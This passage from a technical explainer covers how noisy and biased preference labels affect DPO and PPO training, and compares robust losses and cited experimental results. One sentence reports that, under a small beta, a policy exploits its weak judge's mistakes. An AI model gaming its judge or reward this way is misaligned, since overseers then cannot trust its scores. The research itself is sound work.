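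High variance therefore helps only if it reflects differences between good and bad replies. Random noise also raises the variance, but the model learns nothing useful from it. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues warn that such inflation can cause problems. GRPO also rescales rewards when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If the scores in a group differ mainly because of noise, this amplifies the noise.

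A reward can vary a lot and still carry only a weak signal about intermediate text, because much of the variance may come from other sources. In the plan example, the reward has a variance of 0.2275. The choice of plan accounts for 0.0225 of that, or about 10%, and the rest comes from whether the answer is right once the plan is fixed.

Compressed scores don't slow DPO if a reward model supplies hard labels, because 1.00 against 0.99 gives the same label as 1 against 0.

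### DPO trained on wrong labels

Gao and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect DPO. A 770M model wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies. The researchers treated an 11B reward model's preferences as the correct labels, added errors at chosen rates, and measured how often the trained model's output beat the starting model's.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were completely random. Increasing $\beta$ didn't help and sometimes did harm. Discarding the pairs with the least confident labels helped with some kinds of noise, but it left a smaller dataset.

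Other remedies change the loss. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon$ for the share of labels that are wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the two, while robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts one from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

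If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the text, the reversed terms in rDPO cancel on average and leave exactly the loss for clean labels. But by Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Neither rDPO nor cDPO distinguishes wrong labels from unlucky outcomes. Plan B wins 20% of the single-rollout pairs, and those labels record the outcomes correctly. If a developer treats them as errors and sets $\varepsilon=0.2$, rDPO pushes plan A's probability towards 1. With the same setting, cDPO lowers the learned gap from 1.39 to 0.75. cDPO therefore errs in the safer direction when the noise comes from luck in the later text, although soft labels based on the actual rewards bring the gap closer to 0.30.

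### Both families with the same noise

In a direct comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. A separate sentiment classifier scored the finished reviews from 0 to 1.

| Method | Clean labels | 40% reversed | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
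| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The last two columns also use the data with reversed labels. The reinforcement learning runs use the corrected loss to train the reward model, then apply PPO as usual.

DPO did better in this test, but its lead is uncertain. DPO's score on the noisy data was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so stopping at a different point could have reversed the ranking. The robust loss had the advantage of a known error rate. Writing a positive review is also an easy task, and the scores cover only finished text. There seems to be no published test of this kind on plans or reasoning steps in which both families receive the same noise.

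Results with other kinds of error are mixed. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model in small controlled tests. DPO did better when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, while reinforcement learning did better when the reward model was adequate but the policy was limited. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, fitting a reward model takes fewer samples than learning the same reward through DPO.

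*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) provides some evidence on how repeatable DPO and PPO are. It trained Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and compared the resulting changes in the model's weights. The changes from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.998 or more with DPO and 0.87 to 0.93 with PPO, where 1 means the same direction. When the paper subtracted the change produced by training on reversed preferences, PPO's similarity dropped to between 0.21 and 0.26. The paper suggests that this is because PPO is sensitive to reward noise. But in PPO the model generates its own training text, so a new seed also changes the data, while DPO uses the same pairs every time.

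### Errors that follow a pattern

Real judges' mistakes are rarely independent of the text. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models supervise larger ones in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. In one test, Gemma 2B wrote the solutions used to fine-tune Mistral 7B, then judged which of Mistral's new solutions were better. Over several rounds of DPO, the larger model improved little or not at all. The same happened in three other set-ups, including one in which a 70B model wrote database queries. When the researchers replaced the small judge with a perfect one, DPO worked, even from the same flawed starting model.

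They trace the failure to a trade-off in choosing $\beta$. With unreliable labels, a small $\beta$ let the policy exploit the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevented this but kept the policy too close to a starting model that had learned the small model's errors. Gao and colleagues had found no benefit from a larger $\beta$, perhaps because they added errors at random, which gives the policy less of a pattern to exploit.

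Ye and colleagues' alternative uses comparisons to repair the fine-tuning data. It trains two models, each on half of the demonstrations, and has each write new answers for the other half. The judge compares the old and new answers, at most 15% of the demonstrations change in each round, and a new model is trained from scratch on the result. This method beat DPO in all four set-ups. It takes three fine-tuning runs per round, and it gives every token of a demonstration equal weight, so it doesn't credit individual steps. Ye and colleagues did not test a reward model with PPO, so the result doesn't show that DPO is weaker than reward-model methods under poor supervision.

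Losses designed for random errors also have trouble with patterned ones. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, added pairs in which the label always favoured the longer reply. They trained Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare its replies with reference replies. With 30% of the data biased, the results were:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Average reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
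| DPO | 36.2 | 407 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 |
| CNRPO (their method) | 48.9 | 363 |

Robust DPO won most often but also wrote the longest replies. If GPT-4 prefers long replies too, part of that win rate reflects the bias the loss was meant to remove. In a second test, the biased labels favoured harmful replies. When 15% of the labels were biased this way, the replies' harmfulness score was 3.96 for robust DPO, 3.67 for plain DPO and 2.94 for CNRPO. CNRPO first learns each bias from a separate set of examples and then steers away from it, so developers have to know in advance which biases to look for.

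### What it costs to reduce the noise

Running more rollouts is the simplest way to reduce the effect of chance, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Soft labels need no extra computation if the rewards already exist, but they do need a scale, such as the factor of 7 that Arnesen and colleagues used. Changing the scale changes the gaps that DPO learns.

Scoring coarser units reduces noise for a fixed number of rollouts. With 900 rollouts, a developer can test one solution at 100 points with nine rollouts each, or at ten points with 90 each. The second option cuts the standard error at each point by a factor of about three, but a good step and a bad step in the same segment then receive the same credit.

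Batch-invariant kernels eliminate replay noise but slow generation. Reusing the stored cache instead leaves some disagreement, as Matteson found in repeated runs. Li and colleagues address old weights by updating the generator whenever too few of its samples still carry much weight, which prevented collapses in their 1.7B model. Each update loses some of the speed that developers gained by letting the generator run ahead.

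Matteson and Zhang both recommend repeating nominally identical branches to measure the noise floor, which is how much results differ when nothing has changed. This takes one extra batch of rollouts. In the plan example, if a developer tests plan A twice with eight rollouts each time, the two success rates differ by 0.25 or more in 34% of cases. A lead of 0.25 over another plan, measured the same way, would therefore be weak evidence that plan A is better.
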